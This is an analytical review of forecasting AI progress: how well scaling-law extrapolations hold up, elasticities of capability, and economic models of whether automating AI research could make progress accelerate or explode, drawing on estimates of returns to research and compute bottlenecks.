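The best-known successful extrapolation is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company fitted a power law with a floor to runs that used the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, and the prediction was very close. In the invented example, an error of about 0.1 in the floor shifts a prediction across that gap in compute by 3 to 4 percent, so OpenAI probably had both the floor and the exponent nearly right.

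OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were accurate at most difficulty levels, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. This evidence covers only one model, and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

Tests from 2026 extrapolate over much shorter ranges. Zhong (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, used small versions of recommendation models, which rank items for users, to predict how changes would affect the full-sized versions. Even the simplest method, which used the small model's result as the prediction, had errors no larger than the variation between repeated full-size runs. The small models used 12 to 21 percent of the full-size compute.

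Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, fitted a rule for choosing training settings such as weight decay and found it still nearly optimal at 16 times the compute used for the fit. Their headline result extrapolates much further. For a training run of 10²⁹ operations on 5 trillion tokens, their law gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule. Testing the settings at 16 times the compute provides little evidence about whether that parameter count is right.

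The table compares these distances with those of two studies described earlier. The third column shows how long frontier training compute takes to grow by the same factor at a rate of 4.5-fold a year.

| Prediction | Compute beyond the fitted runs | Equivalent growth at the frontier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of a reinforcement-learning run, Khatri and colleagues | 2 times | 6 months | 0.645 predicted, about 0.65 reached |
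| Benchmark accuracy, Krajewski and colleagues | up to 6.7 times | 15 months | within about 2 points on average |
| Recommendation models, Zhong | 5 to 8 times | 12 to 17 months | within run-to-run variation |
| Training settings, Vegesna and colleagues | 16 times | 22 months | nearly optimal |
| GPT-4's success on programming problems | at least 1,000 times | 4.6 years | good, except on the easiest |
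| GPT-4's loss | at least 10,000 times | 6.1 years | very close |

All six predictions held the training methods roughly constant. Forecasts across models from different developers have been less accurate. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each forecasting method to the oldest group and used it to predict the next, then added that group to the data and repeated this.

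Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from pretraining compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either an Elo rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers, or PC-1, a score that summarises what many benchmarks have in common. The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points) for the best models of their time.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
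|---|---|---|
| none | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Compute and release date were each almost linearly related to both intermediate measures, with an R² of at least 0.91. Yet forecasts that used compute to predict Elo, and then Elo to predict benchmark scores, missed by about 20 points. Only a few models in each group were at the frontier, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain. In forecasts that used an intermediate measure, release date did better than compute, probably because it also reflects better training methods, which a slope on compute alone leaves out.

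Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. For January 2026, they predicted 54 percent for models with a simple set of tools and 87 percent for the best available setups. Anthropic had reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If that was still close to the best score in January, the higher forecast was about six points too high, well within the error the backtest would suggest.

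The gap between the two forecasts shows how much scores depend on the setup used to run the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent with the researchers' simple setup and 62.2 percent with the best public one. The forecast assumed that scores could reach 100 percent, so mistakes in the test would make it too optimistic at high scores.

### An elasticity that starts at five and falls below one

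A study of computer vision gives a clear example of increasing returns that don't last. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated how much human work an image classifier can replace for a given investment in training. They took a vision model that had already learned from general images and trained it further on tasks with 2, 10, 100 or 500 possible answers, or classes. They varied the model size, the amount of data and the length of training, and fitted

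H = e^k × (α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G)

H is the classifier's loss, D the number of training images, T the number of training steps and M the number of parameters. The other letters are constants, and all except G depend on the number of classes. This is the Chinchilla formula with an added penalty for too few training steps.

The output they care about is r, the share of human work on the task that the classifier replaces:

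r = (H_guess − H) / (H_guess − H_required)

H_guess is the loss from random guessing, and H_required is the loss that corresponds to a human worker's usual accuracy. The table shows what the fit implies for a task with 1,000 classes.

| | Small scale | Medium scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Parameters | 250,000 | 5 million |
| Share of work replaced | 8.0% | 63.6% |
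| Elasticity with respect to data | 0.088 | 0.006 |
| Elasticity with respect to steps | 3.459 | 0.188 |
| Elasticity with respect to model size | 1.629 | 0.075 |
| Sum of the three | 5.176 | 0.269 |

At small scale, increasing every input by 1 percent raises the share of work replaced by about 5 percent, so returns to scale are strongly increasing. At medium scale, the same change raises the share by about a quarter of a percent. Extending the small-scale elasticities to the medium-scale inputs would give about a 39,000-fold increase in the share, while the formula gives an eightfold increase.

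The loss hardly contributes to this fall. Under the fitted constants, one percent more of every input lowers the loss by about 0.45 percent at both scales. The difference comes from measuring progress from the level of random guessing. At small scale the classifier barely beats guessing, so a slight improvement in loss is a large proportional gain in r. When the required loss is close to zero, the summed elasticity is roughly

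0.45 × (1 − r)/r

which drops below one once the classifier replaces about 31 percent of the work. The 500-class task fits this pattern. With the small-scale inputs, the classifier already replaces 35 percent of the work, and the elasticities sum to 0.849.

The elasticities in both columns of the table are calculated by extrapolation, because none of the experiments had more than 500 classes. The estimated G is also negative (−0.296), so the formula would give an impossible negative loss if every input were large enough. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues checked the formula against a fifth of their observations and got an R² of 0.963, but those observations came from the same experiments, so the check tested the fit only within its range. They warn against relying on the formula far outside that range.

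The constants do not carry over to language models. They describe classifiers with at most 88 million parameters, and r depends on an assumption that human working time rises in proportion to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. The arithmetic applies more widely, because any skill measured as an improvement on a starting level near zero can show a very high elasticity at first. The gain from reinforcement learning does so early in a run, and a multiple-choice score corrected for guessing can too. Time horizon has no upper limit, so this argument does not imply that its elasticity must fall.

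### What would justify calling an elasticity sustained

If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, it will grow about 1,800-fold in five years. A five-year forecast therefore needs a slope that has held over an increase that large beyond the runs used to fit it. Of the predictions in the table above, only the two for GPT-4 come close to that range, and neither is for a broad measure such as ECI or time horizon.

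Researchers should also record the prediction before they know the result, and the margin of error should be small enough to rule out other plausible slopes. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, an elasticity of 0.45 lengthens the time horizon 7.9-fold and an elasticity of 0.35 lengthens it 5-fold. A test that measures the horizon only to within a factor of two can't distinguish between them. Repeating the largest run, or at least several smaller ones, would show how much of any prediction error is due to chance.

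Forecasters can extrapolate a fitted slope only if training methods stay the same or they account for the changes separately. Even a fixed method can alter the slope if its benefit grows with scale. Davidson gives the invented example of a mixture-of-experts design that reduces the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold at 10²⁵. Over that range, capability would rise about 11 percent faster per tenfold increase in compute than with an ordinary design. The extra slope would disappear if the saving stopped growing.

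Finally, a fitted slope may not hold if an important input is about to run short. Suppose a developer following the Chinchilla refit runs out of fresh text, uses each text only once and puts all further compute into larger models. The elasticity of reducible loss with respect to compute is −0.178 until the text runs out. It then averages −0.144 over the first tenfold increase in compute, −0.084 over the second and −0.044 over the third. A slope fitted to earlier runs would miss this decline, because those runs all had enough text. Kim and colleagues and Vegesna and colleagues found that better ways of reusing data can keep the loss falling, but each method has its own slope, which needs to be tested at larger scale.

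## When an elasticity above one means accelerating progress

If effort grows at a steady rate, an elasticity of capability above one makes capability grow faster than effort, but still at a steady rate. With compute and staff fixed, progress accelerates only if the elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to the level already reached exceeds one. If doubling algorithmic efficiency makes further improvements arrive more than twice as fast, the next doubling takes less time than the last.

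### Jones's model of research

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, R research effort and dA/dt the amount by which A rises per year. The usual form of the model is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one, because people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent φ combines two effects of past progress. Earlier discoveries provide tools for later ones, which raises φ, but they also use up the easiest ideas, which lowers it.

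The growth rate of A is dA/dt divided by A. With research effort fixed, it changes in proportion to A^(φ − 1), so there are three cases:

- If φ is below one, the growth rate falls as A rises. A keeps growing, but more slowly than an exponential. With φ at 0.5, for example, it grows roughly as the square of time.
- If φ is exactly one, growth is exponential.
- If φ is above one, the growth rate rises with A, and progress accelerates with no extra researchers.

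In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, φ is well below one, and steady progress has required ever more research. When research effort grows at a steady rate g_R, the growth rate of A settles at g_A = λg_R/(1 − φ). The ratio g_A/g_R therefore equals λ/(1 − φ), the return to research, r. Economists can estimate r from the two growth rates without knowing λ or φ, provided that A has grown at a roughly constant rate.

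### Capability as an input to research

AI adds a second route from A to its own rate of improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 policy paper, divides this route into two steps: better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. Loops like this are common in technology. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. The effect on progress depends on how strong the loop is.

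Suppose A rises by 1 percent. Capability rises by ε_C percent. Each percent of capability raises research effort by ε_R percent, and each percent of research effort raises dA/dt by λ percent. Multiplying these responses gives the strength of the loop, and adding the direct effect φ gives the total:

feedback strength = φ + λ × ε_R × ε_C

Progress accelerates when this total exceeds one. Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ, which is positive as long as φ is below one, gives

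r × ε_R × ε_C > 1

For progress to accelerate, the product of three quantities must exceed one: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The feedback strength exceeds one exactly when this product does, but the two values usually differ. For example, if φ is 0.4 and the product is 1.2, the feedback strength is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.12.

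The choice of capability scale doesn't affect the product of ε_C and ε_R, because a scale that multiplies ε_C by some factor divides ε_R by the same factor. An elasticity of 6.5 on the exp(ECI) scale is therefore not by itself evidence that progress is accelerating.

In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers, so ε_R × ε_C equals one and the condition reduces to r > 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional model, in which the test is whether algorithm quality has historically grown faster than research inputs.

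Full automation is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for acceleration. With r at 0.8, fully automated research would still slow down, contrary to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. With r at 2, acceleration only requires ε_R × ε_C to exceed 0.5.

### How quickly the doublings shorten

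If the feedback strength F stays constant, the growth rate of A is multiplied by 2^(F − 1) each time A doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − F) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| Feedback strength | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All later doublings included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
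| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.5 years | 20.2 years | no limit |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.29 years | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |

In the last row, the doubling times form a shrinking geometric series, so infinitely many of them fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. That total would be 29 years at a feedback strength of 1.05 and unlimited at the threshold of 1.0, so near the threshold a measurement error of a few hundredths can change the forecast completely.

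The infinite series comes from the equation, which treats improvement as continuous. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that each round of a real feedback loop takes time, because researchers have to design a model, train it and put it to work. Ord calls this the generation time. The doubling time equals the generation time divided by the number of doublings per generation, so it can shrink because generations get shorter or because each one brings a larger gain. Only shorter generations can produce infinite growth by a fixed date, because otherwise only a finite number of generations, each with a finite gain, fit before that date. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a 2026 survey, likewise notes that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next.

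Generation times also have to shrink fast enough for capability to become infinite by a finite date. If generations last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, so capability stays finite at every date, however large the gains are. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, they add up to two years, and even a fixed gain from each generation makes capability grow without limit within that time.

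Suppose that, in the case shown in the last row of the table, no generation can take less than three months. The eleventh doubling would take exactly that long and would begin after 5.8 years. After that, growth could follow the equation only if each generation brought more than one doubling. If each generation instead multiplies A by a constant factor, growth becomes exponential, at a fast rate. Ord considers a similar path plausible, with exponential growth at human speed, then a period of acceleration, then exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

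Cunningham and colleagues therefore reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration requires only that the growth rate rise with A while outside inputs stay fixed.

Even a feedback strength that stays above one does not guarantee an explosion in that sense. Ord gives the example of a system that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continues, A grows as exp(0.05t²), where t is in months, and stays finite at every date. Its feedback strength is 1 + 10/t², which is 2.1 in the third month and 1.07 in the twelfth, and keeps approaching one without reaching it. A strength below one today could also rise later. Ord regards a local measurement as limited evidence, to be considered along with whether the strength is rising or falling and how far generation times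 can fall.

### What can end an acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of AI development than with others, and so to cause temporary growth spurts. In each case below, a link in the chain weakens as A rises.

The superelasticity may be negative, meaning that capability responds less and less to better algorithms. Suppose φ is 0.4 and the loop through capability adds 0.8, for a feedback strength of 1.2. With a superelasticity of −0.3, ε_C falls by 19 percent each time A doubles. If research effort responds to capability as before, the loop adds only 0.65 after one doubling and 0.53 after two, and the feedback strength drops below one after about 1.4 doublings. Capability grows at the rate ε_C × g_A, so its growth slows from the start, even while algorithmic efficiency is accelerating, because ε_C falls faster than g_A rises.

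A scarce input can instead weaken the response of research effort. If every new idea needs an experiment and the compute for experiments is fixed, more capable AI researchers mainly add to the backlog of untested ideas. Human researchers could become the scarce input if AI systems write code well but choose research questions badly. A shortage of data would affect a different link by lowering ε_C. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the opposing argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case data may not run short.

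An acceleration can also stall on a component that AI does not improve. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes only the second more efficient. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A tenfold improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency only 1.8-fold, and no improvement in it can raise the total more than twofold. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.09 over that tenfold improvement. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs a chip at half its maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures, where checking takes many.

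Finally, the gains may be limited to narrow skills. The loop needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms, so AI systems could improve quickly in optimisation, coding and mathematics while the skills that most of the economy needs improve slowly. Broad capability accelerates only if the sum of its own superelasticity and the feedback strength exceeds one. Unlike in the first case, a slowdown in broad capability leaves the loop intact, and algorithmic efficiency keeps accelerating. Narrow progress could also improve broader skills, for instance if a system built for optimisation discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

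### Cheaper training and cheaper inference

So far A has stood for training efficiency alone. Developers also find ways to run a finished model with less compute, which lets them run more AI researchers on the same chips. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat this inference efficiency as a second stock that grows alongside the first. Better models and more copies of them speed up research on both kinds of efficiency.

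Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can then do so together. Suppose training efficiency has a feedback strength of 0.88 by itself, inference efficiency has 0.70, and a 1 percent rise in either speeds up improvement in the other by 0.3 percent. The combined feedback strength is the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two table of these responses, which is 1.10. If either cross-effect disappeared, the combined strength would fall to 0.88.

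### Why Tadepalli's model needs two conditions

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

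Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, α, and efficiency is the output that one unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. Doing an automated task better therefore counts as efficiency. Every task matters, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another, to a degree set by a constant σ between zero and one. The supplies of human researchers and physical compute are fixed, and a developer allocates them to get the most research done.

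The table shows the resulting research capacity for a hypothetical laboratory with 100 human researchers and σ = 0.5. Capacity and AI labour are both in human-researcher equivalents.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 1,000 | AI labour of 10,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 364 | 396 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,099 | 5,525 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1,100 | 10,100 | 1,000,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, multiplying AI labour by ten adds less than a tenth to research capacity, because people still have to do the other half. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Research capacity cannot exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), however much efficiency improves. Here L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

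Capability gains alone fail for a different reason: automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour more thinly. With AI labour of 1,000, raising the automated share from 90 to 99 percent adds almost nothing, because capacity can never exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, which is 1,100. Better efficiency acts like an increase in the number of AI researchers, which is otherwise fixed.

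For a lasting acceleration, both parts have to improve fast enough. Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when AI technology, A, improves by 1 percent, and μ the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. The two conditions are

r × η > 1 and r × μ/(1 − σ) > 1

Each is the return to research multiplied by a response, as in the earlier condition. In the long run, only the smaller of the two products matters. If r is 1, η is 1.3, μ is 0.3 and σ is 0.5, the products are 1.3 and 0.6, and growth eventually slows despite rapid gains in efficiency. Growth may speed up for a while first, but Tadepalli counts an acceleration only if it persists as A keeps rising.

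Nobody can observe the automated share directly, so Tadepalli infers it from the time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to some length, and that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of that length leaves undone a fixed fraction of the work that remained. μ is then proportional to the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to A. An elasticity of the time horizon above one is neither necessary nor sufficient for the capability condition to hold.

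The model covers only the labour of AI researchers and leaves out experimental and training compute, either of which could stop an acceleration even when both conditions hold. It also assumes that some tasks always remain for people, and that better-than-human judgement about what to research counts only as efficiency on one task. Cunningham and colleagues' single condition requires fewer assumptions, because it uses the measured response of research effort to capability, whatever causes that response. Tadepalli's model explains why a response measured today could fade.

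### General conditions for infinite growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when capability could become infinite in finite time without committing to a particular model of research. If capability C always improves at least as fast as aCᵖ, where a is a positive constant and p is above one, it becomes infinite no later than

C₀^(1 − p) / (a(p − 1))

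where C₀ is its starting level. With p at 1.2, this limit is 7.7 times the length of the first doubling, as in the earlier table. If p is at most one and a stays bounded, infinite growth in finite time is impossible.

Some curves fall between these cases and can't be described by a single power. For these, Jafari and colleagues use the Osgood condition, which adds up the time that each small step in capability takes. If the total is infinite, capability stays finite at every date. Ord's example, in which the monthly growth rate rises by ten percentage points each month, meets this condition even though its feedback strength is always above one.

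Like Cunningham and colleagues, they add up the feedback from every route, including compute, data and energy. They also derive ceilings from a facility's power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth. A cap on power rules out infinite growth only if the gain from a given amount of processing rises at most roughly in proportion to capability. Software feedback on fixed hardware can violate that condition, so a power cap alone is not enough to rule out such growth.

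Contrary to their claim, p depends on how researchers rescale the underlying losses. Suppose A starts at 1 and has a feedback strength of 1.2, but a researcher tracks its natural logarithm instead. On that scale p is 0.2 × ln A, which stays below one until A has risen about 150-fold. A test on the logarithm would therefore miss the acceleration until long after it began. Ord shows that taking a logarithm can hide faster-than-exponential growth but cannot change whether a quantity becomes infinite by a given date.

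### More chips for both training and inference

Increasing returns can also appear without any improvement in algorithms. An essay by Epoch AI starts from the fact that a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Let T be the compute used for training and I the compute used for inference. The argument makes two assumptions. Doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. And a developer can keep output constant while cutting training compute by a factor of x, if it raises inference compute by a factor of x^c. Together these imply

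output = constant × I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around one, though this estimate is very uncertain. If c is one and a company uses 10²⁶ operations each for training and inference, doubling either doubles its output, and doubling both quadruples it. The elasticity of output with respect to total compute is therefore 1 + c, or about 2.

This elasticity describes returns to scale at one moment. If the number of chips doubles every year, output quadruples every year, which is fast but steady growth. Growth accelerates only if the output is used to make more chips. Epoch AI's essay illustrates this with an imaginary economy in which AI systems make chips, chips never wear out, and a fixed share of them trains models. Its equations produce acceleration, but less than its informal explanation suggests. In the explanation, T doubles whenever the stock of chips doubles, which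 would give a feedback strength of 1 + c. But T in the equations is the training compute accumulated so far, which lags behind a fast-growing stock. The feedback strength therefore settles at 1 + c/(1 + c). When c is one, this is 1.5, and each doubling of the stock takes about 0.71 times as long as the last.

The trade-off usually works over only a few powers of ten. That is enough for increasing returns if a developer expands both uses together, but only up to a point, because producing a token must take some minimum amount of compute. The essay also assumes stable prices, although a large increase in AI output would lower them.

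Research fits the first assumption poorly, because parallel researchers duplicate work. If the rate of discovery rises only as output to the power λ, the rate's elasticity with respect to total compute is λ(1 + c). When c is one, this elasticity exceeds one only if λ is above 0.5.

### When revenue buys compute

Real AI systems do not make their own chips, but they earn money that pays for them. Compute then stops being an outside input and becomes part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues let revenue buy four things: training compute, data, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers. Their equations apply equally to one company's revenue and to the output of a whole economy. Progress accelerates if three terms add up to more than one:

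- the software loop from before, r × ε_R × ε_C
- the response of revenue to capability, times the combined response of capability to training compute and data
- the response of revenue to capability, times ε_C, times the response of algorithmic improvement to research compute, divided by 1 − φ

For example, suppose the software loop is 0.60 and capability is measured as effective compute, so that it responds one-for-one to algorithms and training compute each. Suppose also that its response to data is 0.2. If 1 percent more capability brings 0.25 percent more revenue, the second term is 0.30. With φ at 0.4 and a response to research compute of 0.36, the third is 0.15. The total is 1.05, so progress accelerates even though the software loop is well below one. The second term could exceed one by itself, even with no algorithmic progress.

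This condition comes from the general framework in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The paper finds that growth becomes explosive when technological and economic feedback loops together overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. This holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough, a requirement similar to Tadepalli's for capability.

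The three-term condition assumes that the stock of each input builds up in proportion to revenue. Jafari and colleagues use a more restrictive model, in which chips and power cost more as orders grow, rapid construction is expensive, and lenders limit how much a company can borrow. They conclude that capital grows at most exponentially. But that bound treats the highest possible profit as a function of capital alone, so it leaves out the extra revenue that a more capable model can bring in, and that revenue drives the loop.

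The revenue loop is also slower than the software loop. Ord notes that some improvements to the software around a model take seconds and better pretraining takes months, while developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. AI companies can shorten the wait by raising money before the revenue arrives, and investors who expect that revenue already finance much of their spending. The loop then depends on investors continuing to expect it.

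## Whether the feedback is strong enough

Progress accelerates on fixed hardware if r × ε_R × ε_C exceeds one. Economists estimate the return to research, r, from historical growth rates. They estimate the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, ε_C, from comparisons of released models. The response of research effort to capability, ε_R, is the hardest to measure, and the evidence comes mainly from experiments with AI agents and surveys of the people who work with them.

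### The return to research

The return to research, r, equals g_A/g_R, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, only if efficiency grows at a constant rate. That assumption is doubtful for AI because staff numbers at leading laboratories have risen rapidly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Suppose λ and 1 − φ in Jones's model are both 0.6, so the true r is one, and the growth rate of research effort jumps from 50 to 100 percent a year, continuously compounded. Efficiency at first keeps growing at 50 percent a year, so the ratio drops to 0.5, and after three years it has recovered only to 0.86. A recent hiring boom can therefore make the estimate of r too low.

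Research effort also has several inputs. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending, because a developer that minimises costs will buy inputs until each one's share matches its elasticity. The number of staff at frontier laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues round both to threefold and use a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, which makes r equal to one.

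Other studies have estimated r for particular kinds of software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covered five fields, and *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) drew on evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science. The table also includes Tadepalli's own estimate and three that Tadepalli cites from 2025 essays by Davidson and Houlden and by Ho and Whitfill.

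| Software | Study | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | – | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
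| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | Erdil and colleagues | – | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | – | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers, which solve logic problems | Erdil and colleagues | – | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Several areas | Eth and Davidson | – | 1 to 4 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are 90 percent intervals and others 95 percent. Most of the ranges include 1. Chess has the best data, from the Stockfish engine, and the lowest central estimate. Erdil and colleagues warn that dividing the two growth rates probably overstates the chess return by a lot. They also could not correct for possible reverse causation, in which people put more work into an engine because it is improving.

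### Why half of Tadepalli's simulations end in an explosion

An explosion in Tadepalli's model requires returns above one on both efficiency (how much research a unit of inference compute produces) and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do).

Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth by averaging four rates, expressed in natural logarithms. Half the weight goes to the fall in inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, 1.17 a year (3.2-fold), which earlier research inferred from the prices of open-weight models. Pretraining efficiency (0.99), image classification (0.92) and the part of the LSTM study's gains that does not depend on scale (0.09) each get a sixth of the weight. The average is 0.92, and dividing it by staff growth of 0.86 gives the return of 1.07. The return would be 1.26 without the lowest rate and 0.10 with only that rate.

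The estimated return depends just as much on the denominator, the growth of research input. Counting experimental compute as a research input raises the growth of that input to about 1.15 and lowers the return to 0.80. Counting only research and engineering staff across the whole sector, who grow in number by about 23 percent a year, would put the return at 4.4.

The capability return of 3.45 assumes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. Tadepalli gets that share from the lengths of METR's tasks. The share depends on the tasks longer than four hours, and only 15 of the tasks used are that long. Fitting all tasks longer than one hour instead would cut the capability return to about 1.4.

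Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from distributions meant to span the published evidence. In 49 percent of draws, both returns exceeded one. The capability return did so in 85 percent, but the efficiency return did so in only 56 percent because its median is so close to one.

Tadepalli says the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on which published estimates went into the distributions, and those estimates are noisy and describe past AI development.

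Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

### Can extra researchers make up for scarce compute?

Under full automation, a return above one is enough only if a growing number of AI researchers can keep making progress with a fixed amount of compute for experiments. That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which a developer raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute.

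Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, and the number of researchers then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. Research effort grows about 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and only twofold if σ is 0.5, where adding still more researchers could not raise it further. Whenever σ is below one, compute limits how far research effort can grow. A lasting acceleration then requires φ to exceed one, in which case human researchers alone could have produced it.

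Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, and got two very different answers:

- When research compute itself is the input, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour can easily replace compute.
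- When the input is the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models, σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but zero fits the data and would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The difference comes from how prices changed. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories used so much more of it that labour's share of spending fell, as happens when companies can replace one input with the other. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on an input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

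The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not observe research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so the regression cannot show how companies respond when that number changes. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10 percent. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both estimates.

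The higher estimate is also less secure than its standard error suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but in their model it would reverse the conclusion.

The strength of the feedback depends heavily on whether small experiments predict what will work at the frontier. If AI systems became better at extrapolating from small runs, the same chips could support more useful experiments, and compute would be less of a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the labour and compute that research teams receive or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

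### What agents achieve with more money

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) offers a more direct test, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, spending on the agent yields more improvement than spending on people, and above it, less.

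To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six improvements worth a total of 9.8 percent. METR combined their answers with a language model's estimates for other contributions and arrived at about 16 hours per 1 percent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The estimate leaves out most of the earlier research that contributors built on, so the true cost may be higher.

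This cost hardly changed while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's model, a stable cost would imply that φ is close to one and r is very large. METR doubts that the cost would stay stable over a wider range.

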